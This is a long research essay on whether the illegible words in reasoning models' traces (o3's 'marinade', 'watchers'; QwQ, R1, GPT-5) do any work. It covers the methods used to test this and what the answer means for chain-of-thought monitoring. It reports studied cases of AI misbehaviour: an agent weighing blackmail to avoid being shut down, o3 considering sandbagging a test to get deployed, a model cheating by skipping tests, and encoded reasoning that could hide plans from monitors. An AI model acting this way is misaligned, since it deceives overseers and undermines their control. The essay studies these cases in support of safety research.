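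An intermediate version of R1 shows how easily readability can be blamed for a low score that has other causes. The base model scored only 59.0% on the AIME after DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up traces. DeepSeek-AI attributed the low score to the small size of that dataset. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised the score to 74.0%.

Other studies disagree about whether mixing languages helps. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) interprets DeepSeek-AI's performance loss as a sign that mixing may be useful. In its own tests, forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their accuracy on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Logic-RL* (2025), by contrast, found that language mixing was associated with significantly worse reasoning.

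The first result may only mean that models reason best in the languages they know best. *Think Natively* (2025) trained models to answer questions in several languages. Rewarding accuracy alone gave higher accuracy than the other baseline methods, but a language-consistency score of zero, because the models tended to switch to English, which many more people can read than the languages of the questions.

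Reinforcement learning can also favour a language for reasons unrelated to how well it expresses the reasoning. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers first taught a model two habits, one tied to reasoning in English and one to reasoning in Chinese. They then rewarded correct answers on one kind of question, but not the choice of language. The model got better at those questions and shifted towards Chinese, because the habit that helped it answer them was tied to Chinese. It also shifted towards Chinese on a second kind of question, where its accuracy collapsed because the researchers had taught it to refuse those questions when reasoning in Chinese.

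Comparisons within a single model show little sign that illegible text comes with higher performance. In QwQ, legibility and correctness were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.061), and R1 was more accurate on Novita, where its traces were legible.

### Claude's readable traces

Jose pointed to the Claude models as examples of strong performance with legible reasoning. Anthropic has since published a more direct test. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it says that replacing the model's reasoning text with a paraphrase did not hurt performance on mathematics problems. A paraphrase would usually destroy information hidden in the exact wording, so the model probably wasn't relying on such information.

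Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematics tasks with written reasoning than without it. So at least in mathematics, a strong model benefited greatly from reasoning text that needed only its ordinary meaning. This benefit is better evidence than readability alone, since a model may be able to choose how its trace looks. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is among the best it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning text.

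Claude's traces may be readable because training pushed them to be. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, an online discussion, says that Anthropic put some pressure on the traces of models before its 4.5 series, then trained later models on data from the earlier ones. The later models could have learned a readable style from that data even after the direct pressure stopped.

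Some later pressure was accidental. Anthropic says a technical error gave the reward code access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also occurred in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6 and an earlier case involving Opus 4.

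Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the Redwood post, guesses that these accidents were not the main source of pressure. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its final output, so training that rewards good output also shapes the reasoning. His guess is about how much of its thinking Claude writes down, but the same mechanism could also keep the wording ordinary.

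If this is right, we can learn little from Claude about what happens to a trace when training puts no pressure on it. But Claude is still evidence that a model trained under that pressure can perform very well with a readable trace. The comparison can't show whether Claude would have done slightly better without the pressure, because Claude also differs from other companies' models in its data, size and training methods, and any of these differences could hide a small loss in performance. Measuring any such loss would require training the same model with and without the pressure, as DeepSeek-AI did for language mixing in its 7-billion-parameter model.

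## Whether removing text shows that it was used

When Jose cut QwQ's traces at the point where they became illegible, QwQ gave more wrong answers. It would probably have done so even if the illegible words did nothing. A commenter on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* explained why with an invented trace, and a slightly altered version of it is short enough to try every kind of edit on. The problem is 43 + 29 + 86 + 12, and the model writes:

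> 43 + 29 is 72, marinade marinade, 72 + 86 is 158, parted marinade disclaim, 158 + 12 is 170

It then answers 170. Anyone can follow the three sums, but the purpose of the other five words is a mystery.

### Six edits to one trace

An experimenter could edit this trace in six ways:

- Truncate it at the first "marinade", which leaves only "43 + 29 is 72", and ask for the answer.
- Strike the five nonsense words and keep all three sums.
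- Replace each nonsense token with a dot.
- Shuffle the nonsense words among themselves.
- Have another model paraphrase the trace. It can turn the first sum into "43 plus 29 makes 72", but it can't reword "marinade marinade" without knowing what the words mean, so it will probably drop them.
- Resample the trace, by keeping "43 + 29 is 72" and having the model write the rest again a hundred times. Some continuations will contain nonsense and others won't, and the experimenter compares how often each kind ends in 170.

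Deleting the nonsense, replacing it with dots, shuffling it or paraphrasing it all leave the last sum in the trace, so the model can copy 170 from there whether or not it used the nonsense. To test whether the nonsense was used, the experimenter also has to delete "158 + 12 is 170" and make the model finish the problem. The table shows how accuracy should then change under each view, for a model weak enough to sometimes get the last sum wrong.

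| Edit | Encoded reasoning | Filler computation | Left over from training | Server fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Striking | Falls | Falls | Falls only if the gap confuses the model | Holds or rises |
| Dots | Falls | Holds if the model tolerates dots | Falls only if the dots confuse the model | Holds or rises |
| Shuffling | Falls if word order matters | Holds | Holds | Holds |
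| Paraphrase | Falls | Falls if the new text is shorter | Falls only if the new style confuses the model | Holds or rises |
| Resampling | Varies with the choice of odd words | Varies with the number of tokens | Same with or without odd words | Odd words vanish on a sound server |
| Striking, then retraining | Probably stays lower | Probably stays lower | Recovers | Recovers |

Jose's idea that odd tokens cue particular steps makes the same predictions as encoded reasoning wherever the choice of token matters.

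Removing the illegible text should lower accuracy on every view of what that text does, so the 36% increase in wrong answers that Jose found can't show which view is right. Comparing the effect of deleting the text with the effect of replacing it with dots would help to show whether it is filler, and retraining the model would help to show whether it is left over from training.

### What a truncated trace loses

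Truncating the sum removes 158 and 170 along with the nonsense, so the model loses two readable results it had already worked out. Jose's rerun with smaller chunks doesn't solve this problem, because even a cut exactly at the first "marinade" removes every sum after it.

Truncation also forces an early answer. With only 72 to go on, the model has to add 86 and 12 without writing anything down. It would face the same difficulty if someone cut off a trace in perfect English after the first sum. A useful control would cut fully readable traces of similar length at the same point. If accuracy fell just as far, the illegibility of the missing text would not explain the drop.

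Researchers originally used truncation to test whether a model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence and checked whether the model still gave the same answer as with the full text. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

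Their results also show that a model's answers can depend on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. Truncation affected answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, more than on any other task except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a text, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, yet truncation affected the answers about as much as on some tasks where reasoning helped. Jose partly avoided this problem by counting wrong answers instead of changed ones.

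Changing a reasoning trace can lower accuracy even when no text is removed. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes an exploratory test in which a model only had to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark dropped by 7%. No text was deleted or reworded, so the drop was mostly an effect of moving the reasoning off-distribution.

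Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, accidentally found a larger effect of this kind. Garcia replaced the last line of some worked solutions with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, then got 41 of 100 problems right, and in 58 cases it gave a number with the wrong sign. When Garcia used "The calculation above gives the result." instead, Phi-3-mini got 90% right. Neither sentence contains any information about the problem, so the 49-point difference came entirely from how the model reacted to the wording. The first sentence also led a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases.

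### Answers the model can copy

Edits that leave the readable text intact can instead miss real use of the illegible text. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar risk when they paraphrased reasoning to look for information hidden in its wording. Their model almost always stated its answer in the last few steps, so a paraphrase of the whole text would have kept that answer, and the model would have repeated it. They therefore paraphrased only the beginning, using a model that couldn't see the question, and had the original model write the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on nearly every task.

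Garcia measured how much models rely on a stated answer, using worked solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each solution ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". Changing the numbers and operations in the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same changes lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the end of the solution had looked essential mainly because it contained the answer.

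Garcia also combined correct and corrupted working with correct and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often two models then gave the correct answer.

| Working | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered far more than the working, at least for these small models. Larger models were harder to mislead. In a related test with correct working and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1% of the time. QwQ also has about 32 billion parameters, so it might resist a wrong answer on grade-school sums, which a model of that size can easily redo from the working. GPQA questions are much harder to redo in a single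 step, so QwQ may still depend on the answer in its trace when it answers them.

While writing their traces, however, Garcia's models had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, so they apparently did compute as they went along. Testing how a model reads a finished trace therefore reveals little about how it used the text when writing it. In the sum, "marinade marinade" might have helped the model get from 72 to 158. Once 158 is in the trace, the model no longer needs that help, and removing the words won't hurt its performance. A small drop in performance after removal is weak evidence that the words were unused, unless the model had to work out the next result again itself.

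### Finding the words to strike

Striking out nonsense works only if the editor can identify it, and Jose doubted that any model could do so reliably. He said that even the researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research who published samples of o3's traces often couldn't pick out the important words. One of Jose's examples of garbled text ends with "leading possibly to three product calculation", and the correct answer was three. If an editor struck the whole passage, accuracy might fall because the model could no longer copy "three", even if it had made no use of the gibberish around it.

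An editor that removes too much text can also greatly reduce accuracy. Anthropic trained a base model on traces with words removed at random. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. These models had trained on the edited traces, so retraining doesn't protect a model from careless editing. If an editor mistook one in five readable words for nonsense, accuracy could fall sharply even if the real nonsense had no effect on it.

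Experimenters could compare removing the illegible text with removing the same number of words at random from a second copy of each trace. This would be a better comparison than leaving the trace untouched. If removing the illegible text hurt performance much less than removing random words, the illegible text would matter less than ordinary text, though it could still be of some use.

### Text the model would have written itself

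A more direct way to avoid unfamiliar text is to let the model write the replacement. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two in scenarios where an AI agent might threaten to expose private information. In one, the agent learns that a company's technology chief is having an affair and is about to erase the agent.

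The researchers took traces from open reasoning models and inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from a different model or from the same model's traces in another context. For the on-policy version, they resampled the model at the chosen point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

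Foreign sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences, which the model had produced at that point, had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. In the lines that followed, the models did not react to 24% to 28% of the foreign sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. In their 2026 slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats foreign text as "not me" or "not relevant" and then ignores or overwrites it.

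Resampled sentences may have larger effects partly because they are more relevant, and not only because they are more familiar. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to what the model has just written, while "But I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere. The pattern was also weaker on mathematics problems, where 32% of resampled sentences had no local effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. That makes it risky to apply the blackmail results to QwQ's science questions.

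Together with Garcia's accident, these results show that unfamiliar text can affect a model too little or too much. A meaningless sentence strongly affected Phi-3-mini, while the blackmail models were often unaffected by meaningful ones. So an experimenter can't correct for off-distribution effects by subtracting a fixed amount from the drop in accuracy.

Resampling can also deal with QwQ's tendency to write new reasoning in place of whatever Jose removed. Whenever a deleted idea reappears, Macar and colleagues resample again, and they count how many rounds it takes before the idea stays away. They then measure the importance of a sentence S_i using only traces in which nothing like it returns:

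importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | nothing like S_i appears from position i onward) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the model's decision with the sentence in place and A′ is its decision without it. The KL divergence between their distributions is 0 if removing the sentence changes nothing. If the only possible outcomes were right and wrong, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% would give a divergence of about 0.002.

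Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after one to four rounds of deletion. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. A simpler measure, which didn't check whether the idea came back later, showed little difference between kinds of sentence. Anyone who deletes illegible text once and lets the model continue could be misled in the same way, because the model may bring the deleted idea back later.

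To apply this method to the sum, the experimenter would keep "43 + 29 is 72" and resample the rest until it contained no nonsense. The model would have written every word itself, so a drop in accuracy couldn't be due to text from another source. But Macar and colleagues recognize a returning idea by comparing the meanings of sentences, which may not work on gibberish. Also, if the model tends to write nonsense after making a mistake, the clean continuations will contain fewer mistakes and so look more accurate, whether or not the model uses the nonsense.

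Bernick's prefill test also kept the traces intact. Illegible traces seemed to help QwQ, but the apparent benefit disappeared once Bernick controlled for their length. Bernick had first planned to measure how much each sentence contributed, using an earlier method from the group behind *Thought Branches*, but prefilled whole traces instead. A whole trace usually contains the answer it led to, which QwQ could copy. The test therefore mainly shows which traces had reached the right answer, not what would happen without the illegible text.

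### Retraining on edited traces

If a model performs badly only because an edited trace is unfamiliar, training it on edited traces should restore its performance. Fabien Roger had already used this approach, called paraphrase-and-distil, to look for encoded reasoning in Claude. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.

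Anthropic reports that the two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH over 1,500 samples, so the exact wording of the original traces evidently wasn't very important. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, which shows that the reasoning itself was important.

Jose cited this work as showing a loss of about 3 to 4%, but the original result seems to have been smaller. In a comment under *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger gave an estimate that implies a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point on each score. Jose may have been thinking of a variant that scored somewhat lower, in which Claude paraphrased each trace in separate chunks.

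Neither figure is a good comparison for QwQ, which had no such retraining. The 7% loss from tagged blocks is a closer one, because that model wasn't retrained either. But cutting off the end of a trace changes it far more than adding tags does, so the side effects could be larger.

Roger used the 1.4-point gap to estimate how much encoded reasoning there could be. A paraphrase might preserve some hidden information, for example by consistently turning numbered lists into bulleted ones, so he assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between the wording and the hidden information. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the gap, or about 7 points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. A 5-point gap on a future model would have worried him a great deal, because the same calculation would give a limit of 25 points.

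Some readers wanted to test the model without retraining it. They suggested pausing after each paragraph, having another model paraphrase it, and letting the original model continue from the paraphrase. Roger thought this could hurt accuracy even if the model didn't depend on the original wording, because the model would imitate the paraphrases and its imitations would then be paraphrased. As a compromise, he proposed first training the model on traces whose opening chunks are paraphrased, so that it is used to them when the test begins.

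Roger's test for illegible text, which the SPAR researchers described but didn't run, also relies on retraining. For the sum, one copy of the model would learn from traces that include "marinade" and the other from traces with only the three sums. If the second copy did just as well, that would mean a model doesn't need the nonsense to solve such problems.

The original model might still have used the removed text. During retraining, a model can learn a different way to do the same task, just as the loan model could have learned to decide without the written analysis it relied on. The comparison could also hide a real loss. Gibberish is probably harder for a base model to imitate than clean English, so the copy trained on the original traces would start at a disadvantage. If the cleaned traces lacked something useful, that disadvantage might cancel out the loss.

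Roger was 90% confident that removing the illegible text and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3% for any of the models Jose had studied. He guessed that careful editing could bring the drop below 1%. For traces at least as illegible as o3's are on average, Jose expected a drop of more than 3%, but a smaller one than in his truncation test. Both could be right, because their forecasts were about different models. Roger's covered QwQ and R1, whose traces Jose considers fairly legible about half the time.

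Settling a disagreement over 3% would take a large test. With one attempt at each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, larger than the disputed effect. Repeated attempts or more questions would reduce that error.

Jose wanted to run the experiment himself but gave up after leaving it in his drafts for months. Anyone with enough computing power could try it on QwQ, an open model. Testing Jose's guess on o3 itself would require o3's raw traces and weights, which only OpenAI has.

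## OpenAI's models and their recurring odd words

OpenAI's o3 repeats a small set of odd words, such as "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "watchers", in its reasoning traces on unrelated tasks. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes these words from o3's reasoning, so people who debate whether o3 uses them rely mostly on reading its traces.

### What evaluators have seen

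Several groups have seen the odd words, so one faulty server or one strict judge can't explain them. Apollo Research had access to o3's raw traces and published some of them with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. METR, another evaluation group, found what it calls "non-standard language" in GPT-5, and again in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In one trace, the later model wrote that some solutions to a programming problem might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR saw limited evidence that such language had become rarer since GPT-5, but it had only 81 transcripts and drew no confident conclusion.

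The words are also very common. The Apollo and OpenAI paper by Schoen and colleagues compared o3's traces with ordinary web text. A reader who cites its figures says that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces as in the web text, and that the odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests for deception. Another reader first suspected the researchers of picking out rare oddities, then accepted that the words were common but still thought the published examples were selective.

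These reports partly overlap. 1a3orn argues that o3 and the GPT-5 models are closely related, so treating each model's odd words as a separate finding would count the same evidence twice.

Outsiders can't delete the odd words from one of o3's reasoning traces and have the model continue from the edited version, because OpenAI doesn't release o3's weights and normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. One reader thought of using a setting that makes chosen tokens less likely, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for reasoning models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b isn't a good substitute, because Schoen and colleagues didn't find the odd words in its reasoning.

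People with access can run causal tests on o3. Its traces sometimes include remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and OpenAI reports that Schoen and colleagues found that these remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved. But those remarks are in plain English, so the result isn't evidence about whether odd words like "marinade" or "vantage" affect what o3 does.

### The same phrase 14 times

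Nostalgebraist, who reran Jose's experiment on R1, thinks that much of o3's strange text does not contribute to the model's reasoning. Nostalgebraist argued this in a long comment exchange with Bronson Schoen, an Apollo researcher who has read an unusual amount of raw reasoning.

Nostalgebraist gave o3 a phrase of eight odd words typical of its own traces, beginning "marinade parted illusions", and told it to keep thinking until it understood it. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle. It converted the length of each word into a letter, then looked for a message in the first letters of synonyms. While concluding that the phrase was nonsense, it started writing the same words itself. It produced one 14-word string 14 times in a row, added "(lol)", and went on to try a simple cipher. Later it produced similar loops of about ten copies, but never connected them with the phrase it was trying to explain.

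An exact loop is a poor way to carry results forward because, once it is established, each word follows from the ones before it and only the number of copies can vary. If o3 could choose any number of copies from 1 to 14, its choice would carry at most log₂(14) ≈ 3.8 bits, slightly more than one decimal digit, and take up to 196 words to store. The loop could still be filler computation, in which the model uses the extra tokens to compute regardless of what they say. Nostalgebraist thinks that if the text serves any computation at all, it must do so very inefficiently.

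o3's failure to explain its own words is harder to interpret. Schoen pointed out that OpenAI's models write their reasoning in a separate "analysis channel", so a word might work differently there than in a user's message. He too was surprised by the failure, but saw no principled reason to conclude that o3 couldn't use the words while reasoning. Nostalgebraist replied that o3 had written the loops in the same channel where it was analysing the phrase, and still hadn't connected the two.

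That answers the point about channels, but a model may be able to use a word without being able to explain it. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but would struggle to state the rule. If "marinade" only cues o3 to try another approach, o3 could respond to the cue without being able to explain what the word means. Its confusion is stronger evidence against a code it could explicitly translate than against a cue of this kind, and few people in this debate have proposed such a code.

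### "Watchers", "Redwood" and "Myself"

Schoen's best evidence that models use the illegible parts of their traces concerns words that seem to mean something in context. He co-wrote OpenAI's study of metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, beyond what the scenario describes. The researchers tracked how o3's use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed over part of its reinforcement learning. These words were rare early on. Later they became more frequent, and o3 used them more often to refer to oversight or feedback from outside the scenario.

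We wouldn't expect words that had spread purely by chance to share a subject. The shared subject is therefore good evidence that "watchers" has meaning, but "watchers" is one of o3's more readable words. 1a3orn expects models to pick up some jargon of this kind and doesn't regard it as a new language.

"Redwood" is harder for an outsider to interpret. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being evaluated but attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI suggests this may not always be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five sets of tests in the metagaming study, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

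Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about what o3 means by "Myself". Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the persona that writes the reasoning, and "ChatGPT" for the one that answers. Nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but came to doubt it, because most uses outside nonsensical passages seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we". One trace in OpenAI's study has evidence for both views, with "Myself (analysis channel)" in one place and "Myself as ChatGPT" in another. Schoen also notes that o3's instructions always begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, which makes the name likely to appear whatever o3 means by it.

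Even "disclaim" and "illusions" sometimes make sense. In one trace, "ChatGPT is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight" apparently means that ChatGPT should deny being watched. In another, a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction", where most people would write "overrides". "Marinade" is much harder to make sense of.

In other passages, the odd words appear in an argument but add nothing a reader can identify. A comment by one of the study's authors under *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* quotes a trace in which o3 considers doing badly on a test so that developers will deploy it. It reasons that its developers couldn't tell a cunning model from an incompetent one, then writes "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The objection is in the plain words after the colon, since a model known to be capable would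 not look incompetent. The three odd words may have prompted that objection, or o3 may have raised it without them.

Reading the trace can't settle which of these is right. According to the same comment, a trace is often compatible with several mutually exclusive accounts of why the model acted, and choosing one is like reading tea leaves. A word can also have a clear meaning without affecting the answer. If o3 wrote "watchers might check" after it had already decided to be honest, deleting the remark might not change its answer.

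### What Schoen and nostalgebraist agree on

Schoen thinks o3's repeated identical strings almost certainly do nothing, but he is certain that its odd words do something in at least some contexts. Repeating "marinade illusions" 50 times is very different from writing that "watchers might check", and many passages fall between the two.

Nostalgebraist accepted much of this and thought that removing the words would probably harm the model. But o3 often switches between plausible uses of the words and empty loops, which looked to nostalgebraist like an accident of poorly constrained training. Removing the words might also do harm only because it would push the model off-distribution.

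Schoen guesses that some of the words began as vestigial reasoning and that o3 later learned to use them in certain contexts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 podcast interview, he compares them to a person's shorthand notes. According to the show notes, the words have several meanings and no fixed definitions. That would make it harder to test their importance by deleting them. If only a few occurrences of "vantage" mattered, deleting every one could have a small average effect, so an experimenter would have to test each occurrence separately.

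Nostalgebraist and Schoen still disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces this kind of language unless developers prevent it. Nostalgebraist has found nothing nearly as strange as o3's traces in models from other companies, including models more capable than o3. Schoen replied that those companies may have trained their models to write readable traces, so the readability of those models proves little. Nostalgebraist objected that, by this reasoning, no readable model could count against Schoen's view, and the two eventually gave up on the argument.

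Like Claude's readable traces, these more capable models suggest that high performance doesn't require o3's vocabulary. OpenAI's models also have verbal habits in their answers, where there is no reasoning for them to help. Nostalgebraist cites a version of GPT-5.2 that keeps writing that it wants to say something "gently (but firmly)". Some of o3's odd words may be habits of the same sort. But o3 was trained with these words, so it may still perform worse without them.

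### Odd words in a prompt

An online commenter, faul_sname, tried a test that needs no access to the raw trace. faul_sname asked o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle and scattered some of o3's odd words through the request, including "marinade disclaim illusions". o3 worked on the puzzle without mentioning them. When faul_sname used words such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 wrote that they seemed to be a stylistic choice, and they visibly influenced its output. faul_sname tentatively suggested that o3's odd words work like padding, changing the model's internal state slightly in some simple way without carrying the meaning of ordinary words.

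The replacement words weren't a neutral comparison, though, because "glitch" suggests a theme for a puzzle and "disclaim" doesn't. Another commenter repeated the "glitch" prompt and got only a brief remark about wanting a "glitchy feel". The same commenter then tried near-synonyms of o3's words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 briefly claimed that the user had mentioned renouncing references, which the prompt didn't say. Both commenters reported only a few attempts, and they saw summaries that may have left out other reactions.

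Even a large, careful version of this test would mainly show how o3 responds to its odd words in someone else's text. Language models see plenty of stray text in web pages and prompts, and usually do best to ignore it. The models in *Thought Branches* also reacted less to many sentences from outside than to sentences they had produced themselves. o3 could therefore ignore "marinade" in a prompt and still respond to it in its own reasoning. It could also ignore the word in both places, as the padding hypothesis requires if padding means text without content.

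faul_sname later found evidence that didn't fit the hypothesis well. In published traces from a test of whether o3 would underperform on purpose, "marinade" appeared 114 times, and 100 of those were in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Pure padding would have no obvious need for such a fixed order. But a phrase that never changes can't record results that differ between problems, though it could still mark a point in the reasoning or cue a familiar next step.

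### Traces from before safety training

Schoen first thought that the reinforcement learning that made o3 good at hard tasks had also produced its loops. He changed his mind after reading traces from an earlier version of o3, saved after that training but before safety training. Words like "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in that version, but repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer.

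Schoen now thinks safety training caused most of the looping. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on the traces at that stage, so it trained the wording directly, and he was surprised that the result was less readable. He doesn't claim that such training must have this effect. OpenAI released only a few of the earlier traces, and its study doesn't report how often loops occurred before and after safety training, so other people can't check the size of the difference.

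If Schoen is right, the timing supports the view that the loops don't help o3 reach its answers. Training on hard tasks should have made loops more common if they helped, but they were rare when that training ended. The individual odd words became more common during the same training. They may have helped, or they may have spread only because they happened to appear alongside useful text in successful traces.

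Nostalgebraist agreed that the loops probably did nothing and didn't come from reinforcement learning. But the earlier traces seemed much less legible than those of any other company's models, so o3 would be unusual even without the loops.

### Placeholders and foreign words in later models

GPT-5 uses some of o3's odd words. It also sometimes writes a pair of stray quotation marks where a word should be, as a commenter noticed in traces from METR's evaluation. It seems to do this in place of many different words, so the marks alone don't identify the missing one. If GPT-5 gets anything from them beyond extra computation, it must recover the meaning from the surrounding text.

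GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning is odd in a different way, with 0.55% of its tokens in a non-Latin script, or about 55 in a trace of 10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, from February 2026, also gives Apollo's figure for a version of GPT-5.2, which is 0.012%. That is slightly below GPT-5's 0.016%, and either rate means only one or two such tokens in a trace of that length. The jump therefore looks more like a change specific to GPT-5.3-Codex than a steady rise with each generation.

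Apollo found that such words often make sense in context. When they do, they can express a step of the reasoning as well as their English equivalents. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of them made sense.

Schoen cites these figures as a reason not to explain each model's odd language as a separate training accident. Nostalgebraist sees them as more of the same peculiarity in OpenAI's models. Neither interpretation settles whether GPT-5.3-Codex needs the foreign words. Someone with access to the model could test this by replacing those words with English translations in one set of traces and with unrelated foreign words in another, then having the model continue from each. If only the unrelated words lowered accuracy, the model would be using the meaning of the foreign words, and English would work equally well.

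## What the answer means for monitoring

Developers monitor reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour that a model's actions alone might not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. How much illegible text interferes with monitoring depends on what the model uses the text for, if anything.

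### What a monitor gains from the trace

Access to the reasoning trace can make a monitor much better at catching misbehavior. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that found two ways to cheat on nearly all its programming tasks during training. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. GPT-4o caught 60% of this cheating when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the trace. The plan to cheat was often explicit in the trace. One trace included the observation that the tests checked only a certain function and that the model could "fudge" the result by making that check always succeed.

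These figures allow a rough estimate of how much illegible text could weaken monitoring. Suppose the part of the trace that reveals the cheating is illegible in one attempt out of five, and in those cases the monitor does no better than it would with the actions alone. It would then catch 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the cheating, instead of 95%. The loss would be greater if plans to cheat were illegible more often than other text. It would also be greater for misbehaviour that is hard to see in a model's actions, such as deliberately doing badly on a test.

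### What each explanation would mean

Imagine a trace that reads "The tests only check one function. Marinade disclaim marinade. I'll make it always return true."

If the odd words are left over from training and do nothing, the monitor can skip them. The sentences on either side already show that the model is cheating. They may not show all of its reasoning, but deciphering the odd words wouldn't add anything.

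If the odd words are filler computation, they don't hide a message either. But the model may have computed whether to cheat while writing them, without leaving a record of that in the text. A plan with many dependent steps would still need words that record intermediate results, which a monitor could read. A simple plan might not need such words, as with the loan model's unstated rule about nationality. To catch something like that, a developer would need to examine the model's internal states, as Brauer and colleagues did with DeepSeek V3's filler dots.

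Encoded reasoning is the worst case for a monitor, because the odd words would contain part of the model's plan while the readable sentences could all look harmless. Having another model paraphrase the trace as it is being written might disrupt the encoding, but it could also lower the accuracy of a model that isn't encoding anything.

The code could cause this problem even if it worked no better than English, so the near-zero correlation Jose found between legibility and correctness is less reassuring about monitoring than about performance. Jose wrote under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that it would still be "pretty concerning" if a model could use some text better than people can monitor it.

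If a faulty server produced the gibberish, the remedy is to fix the server's configuration. Tokens drawn at random contain no hidden plan, and the same model should write clearly on a properly configured server. A sudden burst of gibberish is therefore a reason to check the server before investigating the model. Until someone fixes the fault, the monitor loses whatever readable text the model would otherwise have written.

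### Telling idle words from working ones

A monitor usually can't tell these cases apart. If it flags every illegible passage, it may raise more false alarms than the developer can review, and if it ignores them all, it will miss any that matter. Asking a capable model to interpret the text may not help, since the Claude model that Jose tried only reported being confused.

Even in fluent English, reading a step doesn't reliably show how much it contributed. Du and colleagues measured a step's importance as its advantage:

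A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will end with its original answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added. In one geometry problem, the model twice considered whether it had made a mistake, and the two steps looked much alike. The first left the probability unchanged. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

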